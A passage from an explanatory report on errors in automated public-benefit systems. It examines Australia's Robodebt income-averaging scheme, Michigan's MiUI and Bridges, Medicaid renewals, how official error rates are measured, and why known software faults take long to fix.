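The new project had problems within months. According to Clark and Gleason's (2025) presentation to legislators, *UIA Replacement Project*, the state sent Deloitte a corrective action plan in December 2023 and later revised the schedule. By May 2025 the independent verifier had raised the project's rating from red to yellow. The verifier's slide has a copyright notice from CSG, the company that had managed the MiDAS project. To reduce its dependence on a contractor, the state planned for its own technology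 department to start taking over maintenance once the system was running.

The system, now called MiUI, fully launched on 9 November 2026, about five months later than planned. The agency had shut its website, phone lines and offices for a week to move claimants' records (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). Because of the shutdown and a switch to weekly certification, MiUI may notify some claimants that they certified late, and they may have to answer a questionnaire. *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (Daily Press, 2026) reported that the agency has promised to review each case individually and expects to excuse most of them.

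## Calculating and collecting debts in Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people that it had overpaid their benefits. It often reached this conclusion by averaging their yearly pay, a method Michigan had also used, partly on a contractor's advice. In Australia, public servants thought of the method, designed the scheme around it and kept using it after government lawyers warned that it conflicted with the law. Private companies had smaller roles, collecting debts, reviewing how the scheme ran and supplying temporary staff.

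The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt and paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying law and policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations, some of them on automated decisions.

Human Services had compared its records with tax records for years before Robodebt. Staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person concerned and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer provide detailed pay records. According to Holmes's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the far larger Robodebt plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and officials expected software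 to handle most of them without any staff.

### How averaging invents a debt

Suppose Mia works in a café for half the year and earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Under a simplified rule, her benefit falls by half of any income above A$150 a fortnight.

The tax record shows only that she earned A$26,000 that year. Averaging divides it by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.

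| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's real pay each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her pay after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut to her benefit | None claimed | A$0 |
| Cut after averaging | None claimed | A$425 |

The false cut is half of A$1,000 − A$150, or A$425 a fortnight:

invented debt = 13 × A$425 = A$5,525

Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring Mia's bill to A$6,077.50.

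If Mia had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, the average would have been right. But people who move on and off benefits often have irregular pay. In 2014, before the scheme began, Human Services' own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* (O'Brien and Chen, 2024) points out that most of the errors made the debt too large.

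The process began with a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain a mismatch in their income records. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letter so that people would have to use the website. If someone didn't respond, for example because they had moved and never saw the letter, the software averaged their pay. About 60% of people in the 2015 pilots did not respond, so officials could have predicted that the software would average most people's pay.

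Replying could produce the same result. On the website, Mia saw her employer's name and her earnings for the period, with a prompt to confirm them. Both were correct, but if she confirmed them, the software averaged the total without any warning on the screen. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The government defended the scheme by pointing out that about 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called this a 20% error rate. Both interpretations overstated the scheme's accuracy because the 80% included debts calculated by averaging income, so a false debt like Mia's would have counted as a success.

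### Why the debts were unlawful

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that they get help when they have little or no income. To claim a debt from Mia, the government needed evidence that she had earned too much in particular fortnights, which a yearly total cannot provide.

Officials could lawfully use averaging in circumstances specified in the Act, or if other evidence showed that someone's pay had been regular. In June 2014 a memo from the Human Services compliance branch cited one of the Act's limited provisions as if it gave general permission. Holmes called this a complete misunderstanding, though she found no evidence that the two officials responsible, who were not lawyers, knew at that stage that the method was unlawful.

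Officials had previously gathered the evidence for a debt, but under Robodebt welfare recipients had to disprove it. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and others would not help. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not easily tell what they had to disprove.

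Nobody seems to have checked the legal basis for the rest of the process either. The letters told people "You need to tell us", but officials had not issued them under any power that required an answer. To charge a penalty, officials needed proof that the person had failed to report a change in income, and an average did not prove that.

After a public outcry, the government changed the process in February 2017 so that a staff member had to act before the system calculated an averaged debt. This reduced automated decision-making but did not make the debts lawful, because staff still relied on the yearly income figure. Between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years involved averaging. A human check can correct this kind of error only if the person doing it is allowed to reject the rule.

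### How the plan got through Cabinet

The compliance branch developed the idea in 2014 under pressure to carry out more reviews and find savings. That October, Social Services officials reacted badly to it. One of their lawyers wrote that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework."

Scott Morrison became Social Services minister in December and promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In January 2015 his department sent Human Services its written objections. Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then edited the draft briefing to remove any mention of averaging or of a need for new legislation.

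Social Services restored the warning about legislation to the briefing that Morrison signed on 20 February, but the text did not make clear that averaging was the reason for the warning. The proposal that went to ministers a month later stated that no legislation was needed and that officials would not change how they assessed income. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

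Holmes concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. She found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had known that the proposal was misleading and kept quiet. In Holmes's view, Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why a plan that needed legislation in February no longer needed it in March.

Human Services then launched the scheme in a hurry. Staff drafted a briefing for Campbell on the disappointing pilots, but it never went to her. The department had not tested the website's screens with the people who would use them. In September 2016 the scheme went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week.

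### What the outside companies did

The debt collectors had the most direct contact with the public, and many people first heard of their debt from one. Human Services first told a Senate committee that about 10% of debts in its wider programme went to collection agencies, then about 20%. It later put the share at 42% for debts raised between July 2016 and February 2017, according to the Parliament of Australia. The department divided the work at random between two firms, Dun & Bradstreet and Probe Group.

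O'Brien and Chen report that three collection firms received A$11,609,795 between 2015 and 2021, all of it on commission. Probe earned a percentage of what people repaid, but its representative would not tell senators the rate, according to The New Daily's *Private debt collector paid by commission for Centrelink 'robo-debt' program* (2017). If the rate had been 10%, Probe would have earned A$607.75 when Mia paid her bill in full and nothing when she proved she owed nothing. The tax office paid the same company a flat rate, which does not reward a collector for pressing someone who disputes a debt.

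The threats that debt collectors made came largely from the government. Human Services required collectors to warn people about the severe measures the department could take against them. It also gave a firm more time to collect a debt once the firm had recovered part of the money. The New Daily (2023) reported that letters from one collector, Milton Graham, warned that people who did not repay could lose the right to travel. Milton Graham pursued Rhys Cauzzo, a young man who died by suicide. Human Services had learned in September 2015 that he had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, and Holmes found that his file should have carried a marker showing that he was vulnerable.

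Holmes held the department responsible for designing the collection process and closely managing the firms. She also thought the firms' commissions conflicted with their duty to treat people properly, and concluded that trained government officers should always collect welfare debts. The government ended the private contracts in April 2023.

A review by the consultancy PwC could have exposed the scheme's problems. Campbell approached the firm in January 2017, at the height of the bad publicity, and it worked on the review until June. It drafted a report of almost 100 pages but delivered an eight-page slide presentation, according to Crikey (2023). PwC's staff called the draft the "notreport". Holmes concluded that Campbell had stopped the firm from finishing the report because its account of the scheme's flaws would have damaged her and the department. The news agency AAP reported that officials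 later found no evidence that anyone in the department had received the draft.

PwC's fee was A$853,859. Bill Shorten, in *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, gave the contract's value as A$939,244.90, which is 10% more and probably includes sales tax. After the royal commission, PwC promised to repay the fee. The finished report might have embarrassed the department, but it probably would not have ended the scheme, because PwC was reviewing how Robodebt operated and did not question its legality.

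Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017, and in July 2018 her superiors agreed to seek advice from Clayton Utz, an outside law firm. On 14 August the firm sent a draft stating clearly that the government could not lawfully work out someone's entitlement by averaging their income. Social Services paid the invoice but never asked for a final version. Lumley asked about the advice in December, but the manager who had requested it did not take it to the minister or the head of the department. Averaging continued until November 2019, 15 months after the draft arrived.

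The last group of outsiders were temporary workers. The savings depended on people using the website, but so many needed to speak to someone that Human Services had to hire more staff. The government did not want more permanent public servants, so from 2018 the department brought in workers through labour-hire companies. These workers kept the scheme running but had no say in its design.

### How the legal warnings got lost

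Each department could blame the other. Human Services, which ran the scheme, treated the law as settled. Social Services was responsible for the law but left the operation to Human Services. Social Services officials generally shared legal advice only when asked, and they did not promptly give Human Services the 2014 advice, although government rules required them to.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services lawyers then wrote new advice that officials could use averaging "as a last resort", but they cited no statute or case. The department sent the Ombudsman this advice and withheld its 2014 advice. Holmes found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, had made that decision.

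The plan nearly failed because Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the briefing that Morrison signed, which referred to new legislation. When the Ombudsman's office asked about it, Social Services handed over the 2014 advice, and officials falsely claimed that Human Services had since met their concerns by letting people correct the tax figures. The original plan had already allowed people to do this. The head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, also signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the system complied with the law. Pratt had not seen the 2014 advice or asked whether any such advice existed.

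In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the scheme's service and technology but accepted that its business rules reflected the law. Ministers quoted the report for years as proof that Robodebt was legal. In early 2019 the Ombudsman planned to raise the question of legality again. Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell at Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the passage. Later that month she received draft advice from government lawyers that suggested otherwise, but she did not correct her statement to him.

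Rulings by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, should have stopped the scheme much earlier. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt and directed Human Services to recalculate using fortnightly pay records. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for an appeal. The department followed Carney's order in that case but kept averaging in others. Later rulings reached the same conclusion, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so someone in Mia's position could not know that others had already won with the argument she needed.

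The government also tried to avoid a ruling in open court. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and the department used other evidence to reduce it to zero, hoping to end the case. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, confirmed that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady pay. Leon took five weeks to pass this advice to her minister and six to pass it to Social Services. On 19 November the government announced it would stop relying on averaging alone. Amato's case ended with a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

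Human Services staff had also raised concerns. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. A year later she wrote to Campbell. Holmes found that Campbell failed to engage with what Taylor told her.

### Refunds and the two settlements

The scheme wrongly issued 470,000 debts, according to a common estimate cited in Crikey's *Cut Through podcast transcript 20 March 2026* (2026). Some people had more than one. In May 2020, the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The scheme affected more people than those who received refunds, since some had not yet paid anything back.

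The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for A$4.772 billion in savings and got an estimated A$406 million. Running the scheme and winding it up cost about A$971 million, for a net loss of A$565 million.

Refunds did not compensate people for years of worrying about false debts or going without money. A class action begun in November 2019 sought more, and the government settled it a year later. Besides the repayments, the settlement provided A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. Split equally among 400,000 people, that would be A$280 each.

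The royal commission then uncovered how much officials had known. The claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed against the settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The attorney-general's office expected this to be the largest class-action settlement in Australian history, according to RNZ (2025).

| | First settlement | Second settlement |
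|---|---|---|
| Agreed | November 2020 | September 2025 |
| Compensation, apart from refunds | A$112 million | A$475 million |
| Payment to claimants | 2022 | Fixed payments from October 2026; individually assessed payments from mid-2028 |

The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive a share, and some of those who choose an individual assessment will not be paid until more than a decade after their first letter.

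### Findings against individuals

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and Leon, had breached the public service's code of conduct. Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. NACC (2026) announced on 11 March that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

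The other four people named in NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) are Morrison, Campbell, the Social Services official Cath Halbert and the former Human Services chief counsel Annette Musolino. The investigators cleared all four of corruption. They blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, and he welcomed the finding.

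These results conflict less with Holmes's criticisms than they seem to, because the NACC examined a few specific events and asked whether each person's conduct met the legal definition of corruption. An official can fail badly at the job without meeting that definition. The investigation will not lead to any prosecutions, because the key admissions by Withnell and Wilson are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

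### Would Robodebt have failed without contractors?

Robodebt would almost certainly have produced false debts without contractors. The calculation would have been the same without PwC or the temporary workers. Without the debt collectors, Mia would still have had a false debt, and the government could have taken the money from her benefits or tax refund. Outsourcing therefore can't be a necessary cause of this kind of failure. Like Michigan's system, where contractors had a much larger role, Robodebt combined a demand for savings, an average used as evidence, and a rule that counted a failure to respond against the accused.

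Robodebt also weakens the idea that lock-in explains why errors last. Australian officials didn't need a contractor's help to stop averaging, and the government announced the change within 11 days of the minister's order on 8 November 2019. Reaching that point had taken more than four years because people with the authority to stop the scheme either avoided asking whether it was legal or hid the answer.

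Contractors still made some of the harm worse. Debt collectors were paid on commission, which gave them a reason to press people without asking whether a debt was real. The departments hired outside experts but could ignore what they were told, because as clients they controlled what happened to PwC's draft and Clayton Utz's advice. Officials can ignore independent verification in the same way if the checker reports only to them.

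The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal was another failure of a system run mainly by a government. Over more than a decade, the Netherlands' tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded a full year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing document, which left families owing tens of thousands of euros. The authority chose which applications to check using a risk-scoring model that considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Unlike Robodebt's early online version, the model mainly selected cases, which officials then pursued. A parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Parents had appealed for years, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until 2019.

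## How wrong decisions go unnoticed

Arkansas ran its faulty software for nine months before an expert exposed the errors in court. Michigan's automatic fraud findings lasted 22 months, and Tennessee's missing indicators and Australia's averaging each lasted about four years. In all four places, somebody had evidence of the problem much earlier, but usually they had only a fragment, such as one successful appeal or a few returned letters, and could not see the rest.

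### Who holds the evidence

| Sign of error | Who usually holds it | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | The agency's hearings office | Each ruling settles one person's case |
| Complaints | The agency, legislators' offices, legal aid lawyers | Each office hears from only a few people |
| Call logs | The call-centre operator | Managers use them to track waiting times |
| Enrolment figures | The agency and the funding government | Many people leave because they no longer qualify |
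| Test results and lists of defects | The system builder and the independent verifier | Tests compare the software with its specification, which may itself be wrong |
| Caseworkers' reports | Supervisors and the technical help desk | Workers often correct the case and move on |

When caseworkers correct wrong decisions by hand, they can hide a fault from the people who could fix it. Suppose the software wrongly ends Ruth's coverage because it never checked the category for disabled widows. A caseworker might notice the error and restore her coverage the same day. Unless the caseworker also reports the error, the agency's figures will show an ordinary renewal, and the software will make the same mistake with the next disabled widow.

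Reporting a problem may not help either. Cordell, a Michigan health department employee, claims to have protested from January 2023 about overpayment debts that the department was charging to sick, elderly and disabled people in a food-aid programme, despite a 2020 administrative ruling against the practice. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *State health worker sues Michigan after being punished*, Cordell's lawsuit describes warnings to the governor in February 2024 and to the attorney general's office that March, and alleges that the department retaliated. The allegations concern the state's own conduct and involve no contractor. If they are accurate, a specific warning from inside the responsible unit reached the top of the state government without resolving the problem.

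A contractor that runs eligibility systems in 25 states can see whether the same fault turns up in several of them, while each state sees only its own errors. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argued in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission that "the repetition of the same errors" in Texas and elsewhere showed that Deloitte had failed. Deloitte's Kenneth Smith called the allegations "without merit", Medical Xpress (2024) reported. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because they would need the defect lists from several states, and Deloitte is probably the only party that has them all.

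Enrolment figures are public, but they mix people who lost coverage wrongly with people who stopped qualifying. *New Report Finds Over Two Million Children Have Lost Medicaid*, from Senator Raphael Warnock's office, cites a Georgetown University count that found over two million fewer children in Medicaid in April 2026 than in January 2025. The drop is a good reason to investigate, but some of those children's families may have earned more or found other insurance. Warnock had forced a vote in June on releasing more data about coverage losses, but Senate Republicans blocked the measure 52 to 46.

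Wrongful removals are much easier to spot when enrolment figures are broken down by category. In a state with 1.5 million people on Medicaid, a fault that removes 5,000 disabled widows and widowers would lower total enrolment by 0.3%, which nobody would notice in a normal month, but if that category had 10,000 members, its enrolment would fall by half.

### A faulty rule among 20,000 appeals

An agency can receive hundreds of justified appeals about one fault and still not find it, even though everyone who appeals is claiming that the agency made a mistake.

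Suppose a state ends coverage for 100,000 people in a year, and 5,000 of them lose it wrongly because the software skips the widows' category. Only 500 of the 5,000 appeal. The others believe the termination letter, never receive it, or miss the deadline to appeal. The state also gets 19,500 other appeals, mostly from people who sent a document late, so the widows' cases make up 2.5% of the 20,000 appeals.

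If the state has 40 hearing officers, each receives about 42 appeals a month, and about one of them involves the faulty rule. The officer sees that this widow qualifies and restores her coverage. That decision is correct, but it gives the officer no reason to suspect that 39 colleagues are deciding the same kind of case. Many appeals won't reach an officer at all. Tennessee resolved 84% of its appeals in the member's favour without a hearing. At that rate, only 80 of the 500 appeals involving the rule would be left, or two per officer in a year.

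What the agency records about each appeal determines whether anyone can find the pattern later. Many would record the result and perhaps the reason given in the original letter. Ruth's letter would have said that her income was too high, so her appeal would join the other disputes about income:

| Reason in the letter | Appeals | Decided for the person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | 12,000 | 11,000 | 92% |
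| Late form | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Income too high | 3,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| **All appeals** | **20,000** | **16,000** | **80%** |

An official looking for trouble in this table would start with the missing documents. The income cases look healthiest, since the agency wins two-thirds of them. Now suppose that whoever closes an appeal also has to record what actually went wrong. The income row splits in two:

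| What went wrong | Appeals | Decided for the person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute about the amount of income | 2,500 | 500 | 20% |
| Widows' category never checked | 500 | 500 | 100% |

If all 500 appeals succeed, a faulty rule is almost certainly the cause. The agency can also use those appeals to work out where to look for the other 4,500 people affected, who never appealed and whom it would otherwise never contact.

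Reviewing a random sample of terminations would find the same fault with much less work. Since 5% of the terminations were wrong, reviewers who checked 200 files would expect to find about ten errors, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 20,000. A sample is more likely to miss a fault that affects fewer people. If the rule had wrongly removed 500 people instead of 5,000, the reviewers would expect to find one error, and 37% of the time they would find none.

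Reviewing a sample of decisions also works only if reviewers check evidence beyond the record that the software used. Reviewers who checked only that record in Tennessee would have approved every termination that resulted from the state's miscategorised records.

### What the official error rates count

The two largest state-run benefit programmes in the United States reopen samples of cases, but they put much more effort into finding people who wrongly get benefits than people who wrongly go without.

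Paragon Health Institute (2026), a conservative think tank that distrusts the official Medicaid figures, notes that federal law defines an improper payment as "any payment that should not have been made" or one of the wrong amount. When a state covers someone who doesn't qualify, every payment for that person's care is improper. When it wrongly drops someone who does qualify, there is no payment, so the error adds nothing to the improper payment rate.

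For Medicaid, CMS calculates that rate through a programme called Payment Error Rate Measurement, which covers 17 states a year and reviews each state once every three years. Reviewers draw a sample of payments and check, among other things, whether the person qualified at the time. CMS put the national rate for fiscal 2024 at 5.09%, or about $31 billion, and attributed 79% of that to insufficient documentation. In those cases the reviewers could not confirm the decision, but the person may still have been eligible.

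In the years between, states must run their own reviews, known as Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control. These cover "negative" decisions, meaning denials and terminations, and the reviewers must be separate from the staff who decide cases. But a state has to review only 200 negative Medicaid decisions in each three-year cycle. It reports its findings to CMS, along with a plan to correct the problems it found. CMS doesn't publish a national rate of wrongful denials.

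Food aid errors are measured more even-handedly. The payment error rate, 10.93% in fiscal 2024, covers both overpayments and underpayments. The federal government also publishes a case and procedural error rate for every state, which covers denials, terminations and suspensions. Reviewers count an error if the decision was wrong or the notice was late or unclear, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of those households qualified for help. A state that decides accurately but sends unclear notices can have a higher rate than one that wrongly turns people away but sends clear notices.

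| Measure | What reviewers sample | National rate published? | Financial penalty for a high rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid payment errors | Payments | Yes | Yes, for eligibility errors above 3% |
| Medicaid negative decisions | Denials and terminations | No | No |
| Food aid payment errors | Households receiving aid | Yes | Yes |
| Food aid case and procedural errors | Denials, terminations and suspensions | Yes | No |

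Federal officials have often excused states from the Medicaid penalty, but the 2025 budget law limits their power to do so from fiscal 2030. Starting in fiscal 2028, the same law makes states pay part of the cost of food-aid benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more.

A state under that pressure can lower its payment error rate by removing people who qualify. Suppose it covers 100,000 people, spends the same amount on each, and 5,000 of them are ineligible, so its error rate is 5%. A stricter rule then removes 4,000 of the ineligible people along with 6,000 who qualify. Of the 90,000 who remain, 1,000 are ineligible, and the rate falls to about 1.1%. Officials could present this as a success, although most of the people the rule removed were eligible.

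The imbalance exists partly because auditors can trace a payment but can't know what care a person would have used during months without coverage. The federal government also has a direct interest in money it has already spent. But CBPP's *Medicaid*, Senate testimony from a research group that favours broader coverage, warned that looking for errors in only one direction would probably leave more people uninsured. Low-wage workers' hours and pay change from month to month, so any system that demands frequent proof of income will check some of them when their records disagree.

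### Household renewals in 2023

Federal officials can find a wrongful termination of benefits quickly when they know which rule to ask about. States stopped removing people from Medicaid for three years during the COVID-19 pandemic and began again in 2023. By June 2024 they had removed at least 22.8 million people, Medical Xpress reported. When a state checks its own data at renewal, federal rules require it to check each person separately, because members of one family can qualify under different limits.

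Many systems checked eligibility by household instead of by person. Suppose the data confirm that a child still qualifies but leave a parent's income in doubt. The state should renew the child's coverage at once and send a form about the parent. A system that treats them as one case sends a form for both, and if the parent doesn't return it, both lose coverage. This error was especially likely to affect children because their income limits are usually higher than their parents', so the data often confirmed that the child qualified but not the parent.

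Leo would appear in the figures as a procedural termination, and an official reading them would conclude that his family had failed to respond. The state did not need the form in his case, but the official could not tell that from a count of missing forms.

On 30 August 2023 CMS wrote to every state, describing the fault and telling them to report within two weeks whether their systems had it. Thirty states, counting the District of Columbia, had it. They had to stop the affected terminations until they corrected the fault. On 21 September CMS announced that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back.

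CMS required every state to answer one precise question about one rule, so it did not need to inspect any code or wait for half a million appeals. This method works only if somebody already suspects the fault and can describe it, and it relies on states to examine their own systems honestly. But it removed the main obstacle to noticing a pattern, which is that each agency or hearing officer assumes a mistake is local.

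### Disabled applicants in Michigan's Bridges system

KFF Health News reported in July 2026 that Bridges, the system Deloitte runs for Michigan, had wrongly placed people with disabilities in a plan that covers only family planning. A warning about these placements came in September 2024, and a change followed in January 2025. Both the state and Deloitte deny that Bridges has a systemic fault.

This error would be unusually hard to see in the statistics. A limited plan of this kind might pay for contraception and related tests but not for heart medicine or a hospital stay. Because the person was approved for something, an agency that counts denials could leave them out. A timeliness report would show a decision made on schedule.

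*Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes the case of Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare inflammatory disease who takes eight medications a day. Noon applied for Medicaid in 2025 after losing private insurance, and Michigan turned her down. A lawyer who helped her overturn the decision blamed an IT error. The state took months to reverse the denial, and in the meantime she paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines. Although Noon was comfortable with computers and paperwork, she wanted to give up several times.

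One case cannot show that a system fails routinely, and Deloitte specifically disputed that benefit denials were "routine". The cases reporters can find also come disproportionately from people with lawyers, so they are a poor guide to how often the fault occurs. They may make it seem more common than it is, or they may come from the few people who persisted out of a much larger group.

To find out whether there is a systemic fault, the state could use its own records to list everyone in the family-planning plan who had reported a disability on their application, then check by hand whether each one qualified for full coverage. If almost none did, the denials of a systemic fault would be convincing. If a large share did, the state would know whom to contact. The check would cost little compared with what the state pays Deloitte.

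### What five companies told the Senate

In 2025, senators wrote to Maximus and four other contractors to request this sort of information. In their letter to Deloitte, they said that faulty systems wrongly deny coverage to thousands of eligible people each year (Senate Finance Committee, 2025).

Three of the senators, Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Raphael Warnock, issued an interim report on 20 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026), they found that none of the five companies had supplied the requested contracts or historical totals of how many people they had referred as possibly ineligible. The senators also judged the companies' descriptions of their accuracy checks inadequate.

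The missing referral totals matter more than the missing contracts. Journalists had already obtained Deloitte's Michigan contracts, and a determined researcher can often get such documents from a state. With the number of referrals and a record of how each one ended, an outsider could work out how often a company's checks flagged people who qualified. If a system referred 50,000 people and caseworkers later confirmed that 20,000 of them still qualified, that would be strong evidence that its rules or data needed review.

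The companies' replies mostly addressed their motives and their responsibilities:

- Deloitte replied that its pay does not depend on how many people lose coverage, and that government officials make the eligibility decisions.
- Conduent's answer was that it generally earns less when enrolment falls.
- Maximus denied building, deploying or operating the core eligibility or claims systems that the senators were investigating.

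All three statements could be true even if the systems make thousands of mistakes. Conduent's answer is the most useful, because a company that loses money when people leave has some reason to keep them enrolled, but nobody can tell how much money is involved without seeing the contract. Maximus has a fair complaint if the senators treated it as a software builder, but a company that answers callers or processes their paperwork would still have evidence about what goes wrong.

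The companies might also argue that the data belong to the states, in line with Deloitte's position that states own the systems. In that case, anyone seeking the data could ask the states, but would have to send the same request to dozens of agencies that record appeals and referrals in different ways.

The senators' report shows that the companies did not disclose their error rates, but it does not establish how high those rates are or estimate how many people might wrongly lose coverage because of contractors' system errors. The senators who wrote it are all from one party and oppose the work requirement that the companies are preparing to administer. They still have a good case for more disclosure, including the independent audits they propose. *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) quotes them as writing, "Administrative errors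 in this line of work are not like errors in other fields".

### When the formula is a secret

Sometimes the person affected suspects the software is wrong but cannot check it, because the agency or a company claims the formula as a trade secret. That claim is reasonable for a company that spent years writing code and competes for contracts, but it is much weaker when it covers the rule that sets someone's benefits.

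Idaho gave adults with developmental disabilities an annual Medicaid budget for their care, which it calculated with a formula based on an assessment of each person. After the state changed the formula in 2011, some people's budgets fell sharply although their needs had not changed. When their families asked why, the state would not disclose how it had calculated the new amounts and called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for about 4,000 people.

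The court made the state hand over the formula, which was a set of calculations in a spreadsheet. The plaintiffs' experts could then examine the calculations and the data behind them. They found that the state had started with flawed historical records and thrown out a large share of them (about two-thirds, according to the plaintiffs' lawyer) before fitting the formula to the rest. In March 2016, federal judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process and ordered the department to correct it and test it regularly.

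Because the formula was secret, the people best placed to criticise it could not examine its flaws. A family whose budget was cut could argue at a hearing that $40,000 would not cover the year's care, but not that the state had derived the number badly. The hearing officer probably couldn't have judged that either. In Arkansas, by contrast, the method was public, and Brant Fries could check the software's result by hand.

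Courts can protect a company's legitimate interest in keeping its code secret, for instance by letting the plaintiffs' experts read the code under an order that forbids them to share it. That helps people who already have a lawyer and a lawsuit, but not someone who must decide within a few weeks whether to appeal.

Access to the code would not have exposed every fault in the five main cases. In Tennessee, an expert could have read a correct rule for disabled adult children and still not known why someone like Sam lost coverage. The expert would also have needed Sam's old record, his new one and the instructions for moving data between them, all of which TennCare and Deloitte held.

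## Why known errors take so long to fix

Software keeps applying a faulty rule until someone changes the code, which can take months even after officials know about the fault. Beverly Likens of Kentucky lost her Medicaid in June 2023, partly because a fault in the state's Deloitte-run system blocked her new application online. A lawyer helped her regain coverage quickly, but Kentucky did not resolve the underlying problem until April 2024, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*. The change request, which included a second phase that July, cost $522,455 and took more than 3,500 hours of work.

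### From report to repair

Suppose the caseworker who restores Ruth's coverage also reports the fault to the help desk, which opens a ticket. A typical repair then goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Who can stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | The help desk records the fault and tries to reproduce it | Help-desk staff who take it for one worker's mistake |
| Classification | The state and the contractor decide whether it is a defect or a new requirement | Either side, because the answer decides who pays |
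| Price | The contractor estimates the hours and the state accepts or bargains | The contractor, or officials who control the budget |
| Priority | The agency ranks the repair against other work | Agency officials |
| Coding | Programmers rewrite the business rule | The contractor, or officials who have not settled the policy |
| Testing | Both sides run sample cases through the new version | Either side |
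| Release | The change goes live, often with a scheduled update | The officials who approve updates |
| Search | Staff look for everyone the fault has already harmed | The agency, which may need a second change request |

Deloitte's Kenneth Smith told KFF Health News that the company makes some changes in a day and others in a month, and that "we're often not necessarily the constraint." That is plausible, since the agency ranks the changes and sets their release dates. But the contractor estimates the price of each change, and a state needs its own experts to judge whether that price is fair. Matt Salo, a former head of the national association of state Medicaid directors, said that contractors hold the expertise and are "running circles around the state capacity".

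### Defect or new requirement

A defect is a failure to build what the state ordered, and the contractor normally fixes it for free. A new requirement is something the state never ordered, so the state pays for it through a change request. If Ruth's repair takes 200 hours at $150 an hour, it costs $30,000. The contractor pays if the specification included the widows' category and the programmers left it out. If the specification omitted the category, the state pays, although federal money would cover most of the bill.

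Responsibility is harder to assign when the code checks every category, as the specification requires, but the data that identify widows never load. The software keeps rejecting widows while the contractor argues that its code matches the specification and the state replies that it ordered a working check.

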